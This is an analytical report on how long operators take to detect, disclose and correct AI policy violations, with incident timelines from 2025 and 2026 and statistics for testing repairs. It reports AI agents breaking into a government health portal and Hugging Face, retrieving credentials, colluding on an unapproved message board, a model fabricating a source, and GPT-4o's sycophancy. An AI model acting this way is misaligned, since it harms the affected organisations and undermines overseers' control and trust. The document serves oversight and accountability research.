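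A platform may also have less admirable reasons to prefer the view rate. On a service with a billion views a day, 1.5 million views of violating content is a rate of 0.15%, which sounds negligible. The rate can fall because people watch more harmless videos or because the platform narrows its rules. It also doesn't show how long each violation lasted. The retailer's 30 unapproved refunds among 20,000 decisions a day are also a rate of 0.15%, and over a month that rate could come from one long fault or many short ones.

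Truong and colleagues simulated how removal speed affects exposure to illegal messages. Their model had about 10,000 accounts that posted and reshared messages, and it removed the illegal ones after different average delays. They measured prevalence as the average share of illegal messages in users' feeds, whether or not anyone viewed them. Impressions were the number of views of illegal messages, and reach was the number of different people who saw at least one.

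Removal within nine hours on average cut all three measures by about 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%, and beyond about 46 days removal had almost no effect on prevalence. The exact thresholds depend on the model, in which illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones. Still, the first hours matter more for content that spreads than for the retailer's refunds, where each extra day adds about 30 violations no matter how long the fault has lasted.

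### What practitioners told NIST

Few other operators publish records of individual decisions, so evidence about how they monitor AI comes mainly from what they tell researchers. In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues sorted comments from workshops and excerpts from a literature review into six categories of monitoring. The last column gives examples of these categories for the refund agent.

| Category | What the operator checks | Example |
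|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The approval step after an update |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | The nightly transfer of approvals |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of interactions with people | Customers' understanding of a refusal |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Fraudulent claims just below $200 |
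| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Consumer-protection law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Unequal refusals across customer groups |

Violations of a stated policy can fall under several of these categories. The missing approval step is a functionality fault, but a company could equally treat the approval rule as a compliance issue. If separate teams handle functionality and compliance, each may assume that the other is checking refunds. Compliance and operational monitoring drew a smaller share of the comments and excerpts than the other categories.

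Several of the barriers in the report directly increase detection time. Participants said that logging is difficult across distributed infrastructure, where the evidence about one action may be spread across several systems. The retailer's nightly transfer of approvals caused this kind of delay. When an outside company supplies the model or an application, the operator may be unable to see the relevant records.

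A second group of problems concerns knowing what counts as wrong. Participants lacked good ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with a system's outputs. Such answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to a paper by Dolin and colleagues in the literature review. Participants also wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for acting on a deviation. Without a threshold, a team can watch a measure worsen for weeks without getting an alert that would mark the date of detection.

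Participants had not settled how often to check a system, or whether "continuous" monitoring must be literally continuous. The answer depends on how much delay the operator can accept. According to one comment in the report, many organisations do not monitor for violations of their terms of service, such as the use of modified models to generate child sexual abuse material. These organisations depend on outsiders to detect such violations.

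The workshops took place in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium at the largest. These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. This method identifies problems that practitioners recognise, but does not show how common each one is or how many days it adds. The report gives no detection times.

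### When the correct answer comes late

Medicine illustrates the problem of missing ground truth. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans gives its answer immediately, but a doctor may learn only later, from another scan or the patient's symptoms, that it missed a bleed. If the patient goes to a different hospital, doctors at the first one may never learn of the error.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) explains that most monitoring of AI in radiology relies on later reviews of a few hand-labelled cases. Suppose a hospital runs 3,000 brain scans a month and 10% show a bleed. After a change of scanner, the AI's miss rate rises from 5% to 10% of bleeds, or 15 extra misses a month. Reviewers who check 50 random scans a month will see about five bleeds, and on average will find one extra miss every four months. In that time, the AI will have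 missed about 60 more bleeds than it would have at the old rate.

The Stanford brief proposes a faster signal, the Ensemble Monitoring Model. Five other models examine the same scan, and the system measures how closely they agree with the main program. Low agreement suggests that the main program's answer is uncertain, and the radiologist gets this warning while reading the scan. The method doesn't need access to the main program's internal workings, which vendors usually keep closed.

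The hospital can calculate how often the six models agree across all 3,000 scans without waiting for correct answers. If disagreement rose from 4% to 6% of scans, the change would probably be noticeable within about two weeks. But it might only mean that the hospital had started to see more difficult cases. All six models could also make the same mistake, for example because of a poor image, and their agreement would hide it. The hospital would still need labelled cases to confirm that the program had become worse.

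The wording of the hospital's policy affects which delays it can measure. If the policy requires the program to find 95% of bleeds, a single missed bleed is not a violation, and the hospital needs many confirmed cases to show that the program has fallen short. If the policy requires a senior radiologist to review every scan on which the models disagree, an automatic check can find a skipped review the same day. The hospital needs both rules, because bleeds can still be missed when every required review takes place.

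### Surveys of companies that use AI agents

Surveys cover many more companies than the workshops did, but they rarely measure how long incidents took to detect or correct. A typical example is a Cloud Security Alliance report, which the security company Token Security commissioned. According to Greenberg's *65% of Orgs Reported AI Agent-related Incidents Last Year*, 65% of organisations reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The effects included data exposure (61%) and disruption to operations (43%).

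Greenberg's article does not give the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or a definition of an incident. A company might have counted an agent that deleted a customer database, or one that an employee installed without permission. The sponsor also has a business interest in a high figure. The 65% figure therefore shows little more than that many of the companies surveyed had noticed some kind of trouble.

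The figure also depends on how closely companies monitor their agents. A company without monitoring may honestly report no incidents, so the other 35% could include some of the worst cases. In the same survey, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they had not known about, while 68% said they were highly confident that they could see what their agents were doing. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half of them gave both answers. Some may have become confident because they had found the hidden agents, but they cannot monitor any that they have not yet found.

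The most relevant result for latency is that 95% described their monitoring as largely periodic. Even this is hard to convert into a number of days, because Greenberg does not say how often the companies checked.

Secondary accounts of these surveys need care because they sometimes conflict. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that 82% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey were confident in governing their agents, but Greenberg gives 82% as the share that discovered unknown agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also write in one place that companies actively monitor 47.1% of their agents, and in another that 47.1% lack active monitoring. These statements contradict each other, so the figure can't be used without checking the original survey.

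The same paper cites a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from prompts through tool calls to outputs, and 17% monitored exchanges between agents. The paper gives no sample size for this survey and cites the same reference for it as for the Cloud Security Alliance's. If the percentages are right, most organisations would struggle to detect a violation that arises only when one agent passes data to another.

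IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches has a clearer sample, covering 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi. They report that the share of breaches involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% in a year. This figure does not conflict with the Cloud Security Alliance's 65%, which is a share of organisations rather than breaches.

None of these figures measures time to detection or repair. The closest comes from another survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. This would delay confirming a violation, because an employee who receives an alert needs the record to check it.

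A more useful survey would ask each company when its most recent confirmed violation began, when the first alert or complaint arrived, and when the company stopped the violation. Asking about the most recent case would avoid the bias toward long cases in the fraud examiners' survey, which asked about the largest. Respondents should copy the dates from their records, since people remember long investigations poorly, and the survey should let them answer that they do not know when the violation began.

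### Detection times from AI developers

No major AI developer appears to publish a distribution of detection times for policy violations by its models or their users. Klyman, cited by Rao and colleagues, found little information about how developers respond when users break their terms. A developer may set a target, such as reviewing every report within 24 hours, but the target does not show how often staff meet it. The 24 hours also start when the report is made, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed the violation.

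A distribution of detection times would show the share of known violations that the developer found within a day, a week and a month of onset, and the number whose onset the developer could not date. Developers already have some of the necessary dates because they investigate serious incidents, and they sometimes publish the results. Outsiders can use those published results to calculate latency for one incident at a time.

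## Timelines of AI agent incidents in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into a website of Services Australia, the government agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, without permission. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to compile a timeline, with some times given to the minute.

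### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it got around the restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics and looked through non-public files.

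OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) largely reproduces. The company said its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics and that it had not authorised the agent's actions. It found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. No customer was involved, and the model ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

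| Time in eastern Australia | Event | Time since the previous event | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | – | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the case internally | At most 55 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | About 29 days | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security team finds the email | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
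| 14 September | The team starts to validate the report | About 3 days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | About 1 day | Services Australia |
| 15 September, 5.26pm | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, learns of the case | Same day | Services Australia |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 34 minutes | Services Australia |

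Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date of the access in the United States, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. Measured in a single time zone, the interval is just under 83 days. The difference is trivial here but would matter for a deadline of 24 or 72 hours, so operators should record the time zone with each time.

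The 55 days are an upper limit on OpenAI's detection latency, because the documents show only that the company had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI found the case in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The latency therefore depended largely on when the review began, and if the intrusion had happened in October, the case might have gone undetected for months longer.

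Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs and still did not catch these incidents. If so, the logs probably contained enough evidence soon after the access, and most of the 55 days passed because nobody had examined them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. The company could test that claim by planting similar violations.

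### The agency's share of the delay

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A thorough daily check would find any message within about 24 hours, but this one waited 35.5 hours, so Thursday's check either missed it or did not take place. The agency also has a 24-hour security operations centre, but its analysts seem to have joined the investigation only on Monday night.

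Services Australia took 5 days and 15 hours to close the portal after OpenAI's email arrived. That is slow for a report of an intrusion, but OpenAI had known about the case for roughly four weeks before sending it. OpenAI also chose to email an inbox, when calling the agency's security staff could have saved up to 35.5 hours. Emailing the same inbox on 12 August would have saved about 29 days.

Services Australia had also failed to notice the intruder on its own. Its detection latency was about 83 days if the arrival of a report counts as detection, as with the retailer's complaints. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy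 officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

The notification date depends on the recipient. The agency received the email on 10 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the case only on 19 September. Albanese announced it in New York on 24 September, Australian time. A reporting rule requiring OpenAI to notify "the government" would need to specify which part.

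### What changed after the first notice

In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its statement of 28 September, the company said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. By then, officials had prepared a briefing for the minister that repeated the earlier assurance and rated the incident as low impact. The officials did not have the correct information when they rated the incident, though the rating might have been the same with it.

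The number of affected websites also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's contact with three other government sites appeared normal. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. By the hearing on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

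Even the start of the violation depends on what counts as one. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The first violation was that attempt if OpenAI's policy forbids such attempts, or the access to the portal if only successful access counts.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of the few other cases with such a detailed timeline. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, when OpenAI was running an internal test of its agents' cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI says it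 went public the next day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If the policy required isolation, onset was the first message on the board. An operator that watched for such messages might have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else's systems.

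On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the first breach, depending on the day in April. Without a detection date, outsiders can't tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew.

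Google's case dates from May, and the company confirmed it in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* briefly describes Google's consumer model, Gemini, gaining access to multiple systems. This description does not establish whether a customer was using Gemini, because a consumer model can also run in a test.

The table uses US dates where the two countries' dates differ, except for the public announcement in the Medicare case. "Unknown" means the accounts discussed here do not establish the date.

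| Case | Setting | Onset | Detection by the operator | Containment | Notice to those affected | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's internal training and evaluation | 18 June | By 12 August | Unknown for the agent; portal offline on 15 September | 9 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal evaluation | 11 July at the latest | 20 July | Began on 20 July; completion unknown | Unknown; the victim already knew of the intrusion | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
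| Three organisations | Anthropic's evaluations | April, day unknown | Unknown, by 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Several systems | Unknown; Google's Gemini | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown |

OpenAI took about nine days to detect the Hugging Face intrusion and up to 55 days to detect the Medicare one. The first delay depended partly on Hugging Face's own monitoring, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare intrusion, and the delay there depended on when a look-back review took place. The difference between the delays therefore does not show that OpenAI's monitoring was stronger in one case than in the other.

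The blanks in the containment column have several possible causes. An agent may finish its task within hours, before anyone can stop it. But if the same model keeps running on other tasks under the same conditions, the fault remains uncontained. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, but its account does not say when. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations, but the halt itself may have come earlier.

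At least three of the four cases arose in training or evaluation, so their latencies are weak evidence about customer deployments. Detection may be faster in a commercial product with more safeguards and with customers who complain. It may also be slower, because a developer can search all its own test records but may have deleted customer data or promised not to read it.

### Manifold Security's 59 incidents

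The largest count of such intervals comes from Manifold Security, a start-up that sells software for detecting and responding to problems with AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026). Manifold collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

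Manifold chose what to count as an incident and has a commercial interest in showing that agents are hard to supervise. Other researchers could check the dates against the public disclosures, but they would first need to determine how Manifold dated the first action and which disclosure it used. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the interval is five days according to the victim's disclosure and ten according to OpenAI's.

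Those 70 days usually include the time the operator spent investigating, notifying victims and deciding what to publish, so they don't measure detection latency alone. In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the access and the public announcement, and OpenAI knew about the case for at least 42 of them. Like the application delay in the EU's moderation database, the interval combines two delays. An operator needs better monitoring to detect incidents sooner and a different disclosure practice to announce them sooner.

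A violation can be disclosed publicly before the operator detects it, so the time to disclosure is not even a reliable upper limit on detection latency. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. A dataset that used the first public disclosure would record five days for a violation that OpenAI took nine days to detect.

Right truncation probably lowers Manifold's median as well. IT Brew reported the count as of 30 October, so the dataset could include an incident that began on 1 September only if someone disclosed it within 59 days.

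The disclosures also leave out facts that outsiders need to measure latency properly. Only 24% fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Nobody outside the company can tell whether two incidents belong to one series that began earlier unless the cause is disclosed. Another operator that uses the same model needs the version to tell whether it should search its own logs.

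### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing cases of misalignment in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which is broader than a security breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI calling its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and admitting that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. OpenAI now intends to publish cases even before it has fully explained or corrected the behaviour.

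Any employee can flag a case. Investigators from the safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unclear and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
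| Minor investigation | Further technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex cases, including some that require notice to third parties | No fixed limit |

According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on the slow track, where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Medicare case would have gone on this track. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have too. The framework therefore sets firm targets for cases that mostly concern researchers, but not for those where an outside organisation may need to act. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day limit to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed the agency.

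OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for five of the cases. OpenAI discovered one on 9 August, one on 9 July and three on 25 May, so it published them 38, 69 and 114 days after discovery. All three intervals are much longer than 12 business days. The three discoveries on one date also suggest that OpenAI found those cases by reviewing stored records rather than through separate live alerts.

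OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, which refers to when it found them. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one to October 2025, when a model under test uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be one of the cases discovered on 25 May. If so, detection took between 206 and 236 days, and most of the time between the incident and its publication passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

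The effect of the new targets, like that of the retailer's containment target, will depend on when OpenAI starts counting. If the six business days start when an employee flags a case, they exclude any time between noticing the behaviour and flagging it. Each report should therefore give the dates of the first violation, the first observation and the flag. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report includes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

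How a company classifies an incident can also affect the delay. During the same summer, OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside wiki without permission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated this as a research finding about misalignment and the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face case within a day of tracing its agents. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face.

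OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That code sets reporting deadlines only for serious incidents, so it would not cover every case in the new framework.

### Telling the victim and telling the public

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. There is good reason to check before sending a notice, since a false report can lead an agency to shut down a service that people need. Reports of unconfirmed suspicions would also add to inboxes like the one at Services Australia, where a real warning sat among hoaxes. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, so even a very low rate of false alarms could have produced thousands of mistaken notices.

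These reasons justify investigating long enough to establish that an intrusion probably took place. They are much weaker once the operator knows which system its agent entered and how. The Medicare portal stayed online with the same weakness for another month after OpenAI documented the case, and someone with worse intentions could have found the weakness. The notice was also inaccurate despite the delay, since OpenAI later contradicted what its own email had said about the credentials.

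A victim may also lose evidence while it waits to be notified. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 90 days, it would have had about a week after the email arrived to save those from the day of the intrusion. Kwon concluded that it is better to tell those affected early, even with partial information. A first notice could give the time of access, the system concerned and what the operator has not yet established, and ask the recipient to preserve its logs. The operator can then correct the details as it learns more, which the legal reporting schemes described earlier also allow.

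Delay is easier to justify for public disclosure, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed may help attackers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that users of the affected software may need to hear first. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, thought 70 days was long but accepted that the right interval depends on the incident and on how long the company needs to fix the weakness.

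Affected organisations may ask for silence for other reasons. On 18 September, three days after the Medicare portal went offline, a member of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay was defensible because the agency was still checking its logs and repairing its software, but the most urgent risk had passed. Such an agreement needs an end date, because without one either side can use it to put off disclosing embarrassing information.

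### Cases outside the public record

By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but had described only a few publicly. Its models were helping to search about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches. Some of these may be harmless, but if only 1% of 20,000 were real violations, that would be 200, more than three times the number in Manifold's dataset.

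Disclosed cases therefore cannot show how often agents break their operators' rules. OpenAI gave the same warning about its six reports. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs examined and the share of violations that the examination could find. The typical detection latency is just as uncertain, because the cases exclude undetected violations and companies choose which detected ones to disclose.

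The cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had not found any incidents like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched records that would show such incidents. As with reports to an authority, a company that searches more of its records will tend to look worse, here because it discloses more incidents and longer latencies.

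The 59 cases are also not independent measurements. OpenAI began its look-back review because of the Hugging Face case, and that review uncovered the activity on several Australian websites. When one review finds many old violations, their latencies mainly measure how long before the review each one happened. In a review in August 2026, a violation from February would have a latency of about six months and one from July about one month, even if the same people found both on the same day by the same method. To find out whether monitoring has improved, OpenAI would have to measure how quickly it detects violations that began after it introduced the new controls.

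## Correcting the system and correcting past decisions

The retailer stopped its unapproved refunds 21 hours after the alert, but it needed six days to repair the agent and almost four weeks to correct customers' accounts. Operators can often contain a violation by switching something off. A repair takes longer to test if the system's outputs vary, and when past decisions took money from people, repaying them can take years.

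### Ways to stop or repair a violation

The times in this table are rough estimates, and exclude the time the operator needs to decide.

| Means | Time to take effect | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a permission | Minutes | One kind of action, for every user | Valid requests stop too |
| Rolling back a version | Hours to a day | Everything in the update | Loss of the update's improvements |
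| Changing the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Potentially every answer | Shifts in unrelated answers |
| Adding a filter | Hours to days | Outputs that match a pattern | Harmless outputs blocked, variants missed |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The model's behaviour in general | New faults elsewhere |

Suspending a permission works even if nobody knows yet what caused the violation, so it is a good first step for an agent that pays refunds. It is less useful for a chatbot that gives bad answers, because the operator would have to stop the chatbot from answering at all.

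A rollback works only if an update introduced the fault. An operator that rents its model also needs the provider to keep the old version available.

The system prompt contains instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation. Editing it is quick, but one new sentence can affect answers unrelated to the violation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the newspaper's tests of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion. Most of these changes came from simple edits to the prompt.

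Changing the system prompt can also fail to correct a model's behavior. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes Musk as writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours working on Grok's system prompt but had not solved the problem, which he blamed on the underlying model.

A filter checks each output and blocks those that match a rule. AIR, the experimental system described earlier, took under two minutes to write rules for blocking similar plans. Filters are narrow, so they affect few other outputs, but they miss violations that take a slightly different form. They can also block good answers. For example, a filter that stopped Thai characters in answers to English questions would prevent translations into Thai.

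Retraining can remove a tendency that prompts and filters only suppress. But it can introduce new faults, so the operator has to repeat all its release tests.

### Testing a repair when outputs vary

If ordinary program code enforces the retailer's approval step, a few tests can show that it works again. With a language model, a few answers that follow the rule are only weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the model may break a rule in one conversation and follow it in the next.

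Suppose a violation occurred in 1% of cases before the repair. If the rate were still 1%, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The operator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

After 299 clean trials, meaning trials without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1%. This shows that the repair helped, but the violation may still occur. A repair that only halved the rate would pass this test 22% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

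The operator has to set the number of trials in advance. If it repeats the whole test until one set of 299 trials has no violations, a useless repair has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. An operator that wants to allow one violation can plan for 473 trials instead. If the reviewer or model judge recognises only 80% of violations, the test that allows none needs 373 trials.

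The trials also have to resemble the cases that went wrong. Repeating one question 300 times shows only how the system answers that question. If all the violations occurred in the 2% of conversations where a customer threatens to sue, the operator should draw its trials from such conversations. If 299 of these trials are clean, it can conclude that the violation rate is below 1% in those conversations and, provided the violation occurs nowhere else, below 0.02% overall.

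Running the same trials on the faulty version is useful. At a violation rate of 1%, 299 trials should produce about three violations, so if they produce none, they probably do not reproduce the problem. The operator should also test valid requests, since an agent that refuses every refund would pass these trials too.

### Recurrence and closing a case

A recurrence is a new violation from the same cause after the operator has verified the repair. It means the repair did not work or did not last. The operator should then reopen the case and withdraw the old repair date, so that correction latency is still measured from the original detection. A violation of the same rule from a different cause starts a new series with its own onset. Until the operator knows the cause, it seems safer to assume a recurrence.

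How long an operator needs to watch before closing a case depends on how often it would have detected the old fault. Three divided by the expected number of detections per day is the number of days that must pass without a detection before the operator can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. In the earlier example, random reviews found 0.16 violations a day, so the retailer would need about 19 days without a detection. To be equally confident that the rate had fallen below a tenth of its old level, it would need about 188 days.

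A check of the whole log would have found the 30 unapproved refunds a day much sooner, and the formula then gives a watching period of only 2.4 hours. That is too short, because approvals reach the log once a night and some refunds may come from a weekly or monthly process. The retailer should watch for at least one full cycle of any process that could trigger the fault. If it restores the agent's permissions gradually, it should count decisions as well as days.

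The test for an old fault should still be run on every later release, even after the case is closed. Otherwise an update can bring the fault back, and no one may notice until customers complain.

### Three corrections of chatbot behaviour

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each published an account of a fault in a chatbot in 2025. The Claude row covers only the first of three overlapping faults. Times for Grok are in US Pacific time.

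| Case | Onset | First signals | Public acknowledgement | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 April at the earliest | Testers' doubts before release; users' feedback after it | 27 April | Prompt change late on 27 April | Rollback on 28–29 April |
| Claude, routing fault | 5 August | Users' complaints in early August | 9 September | None before the repair | From 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
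| Grok | 7 July, about 11pm or later | Bad replies seen on the morning of 8 July | 8 July, about 4pm | Replies disabled on 8 July, 3.13pm | By 11 July |

### GPT-4o's excessive agreement

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

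Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the formal evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. The user tests relied on signals of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

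The rollout started on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. OpenAI does not give the time of the first complaint, so about three days is an upper estimate of detection latency. The company changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and started the rollback on Monday. It spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem in a post on X on 27 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first formal statement to 29 April. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May reports no test of sycophancy in the restored version, and the company was only then adding such tests to its release process. The rollback removed the update, but it is unclear whether that counts as a verified repair.

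The update breached a written policy, OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company acknowledges explicitly discourages sycophancy. A copy on Longterm Wiki of the company's first statement links to a section about sycophancy in the version dated 11 April, 13 days before the rollout. But applying the rule requires judgement, and the previous version of GPT-4o presumably gave some flattering answers too. A set limit, such as a maximum share of sycophantic answers in a fixed test, would have made it easier to date the start of the violation.

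### Claude's three overlapping faults

The faults in Claude had technical causes, and Anthropic does not cite a written rule on the model's behaviour that they broke. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) refers to strict standards for giving users the same quality on every type of hardware. The faults breached those standards, so this report treats them as failures of service rather than violations of a stated policy. They are still useful for studying latency because Anthropic gives dates for each one.

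The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of those requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one misdirected message. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Three hundred test requests from one account would therefore not have been independent trials, and all of them could have reached working servers.

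A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. On 2 September, Anthropic rolled back the change that caused it. The third fault came from a new method of choosing the next word and sometimes excluded the most likely word. Anthropic rolled back the method for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

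Users had started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish those complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Detection took about three weeks if it is dated to the investigation. If the early complaints concerned the first fault and count as detection, it took only days, and most of the following month was correction latency. Anthropic would have to match individual complaints to misdirected requests to determine whether the early ones concerned that fault.

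Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

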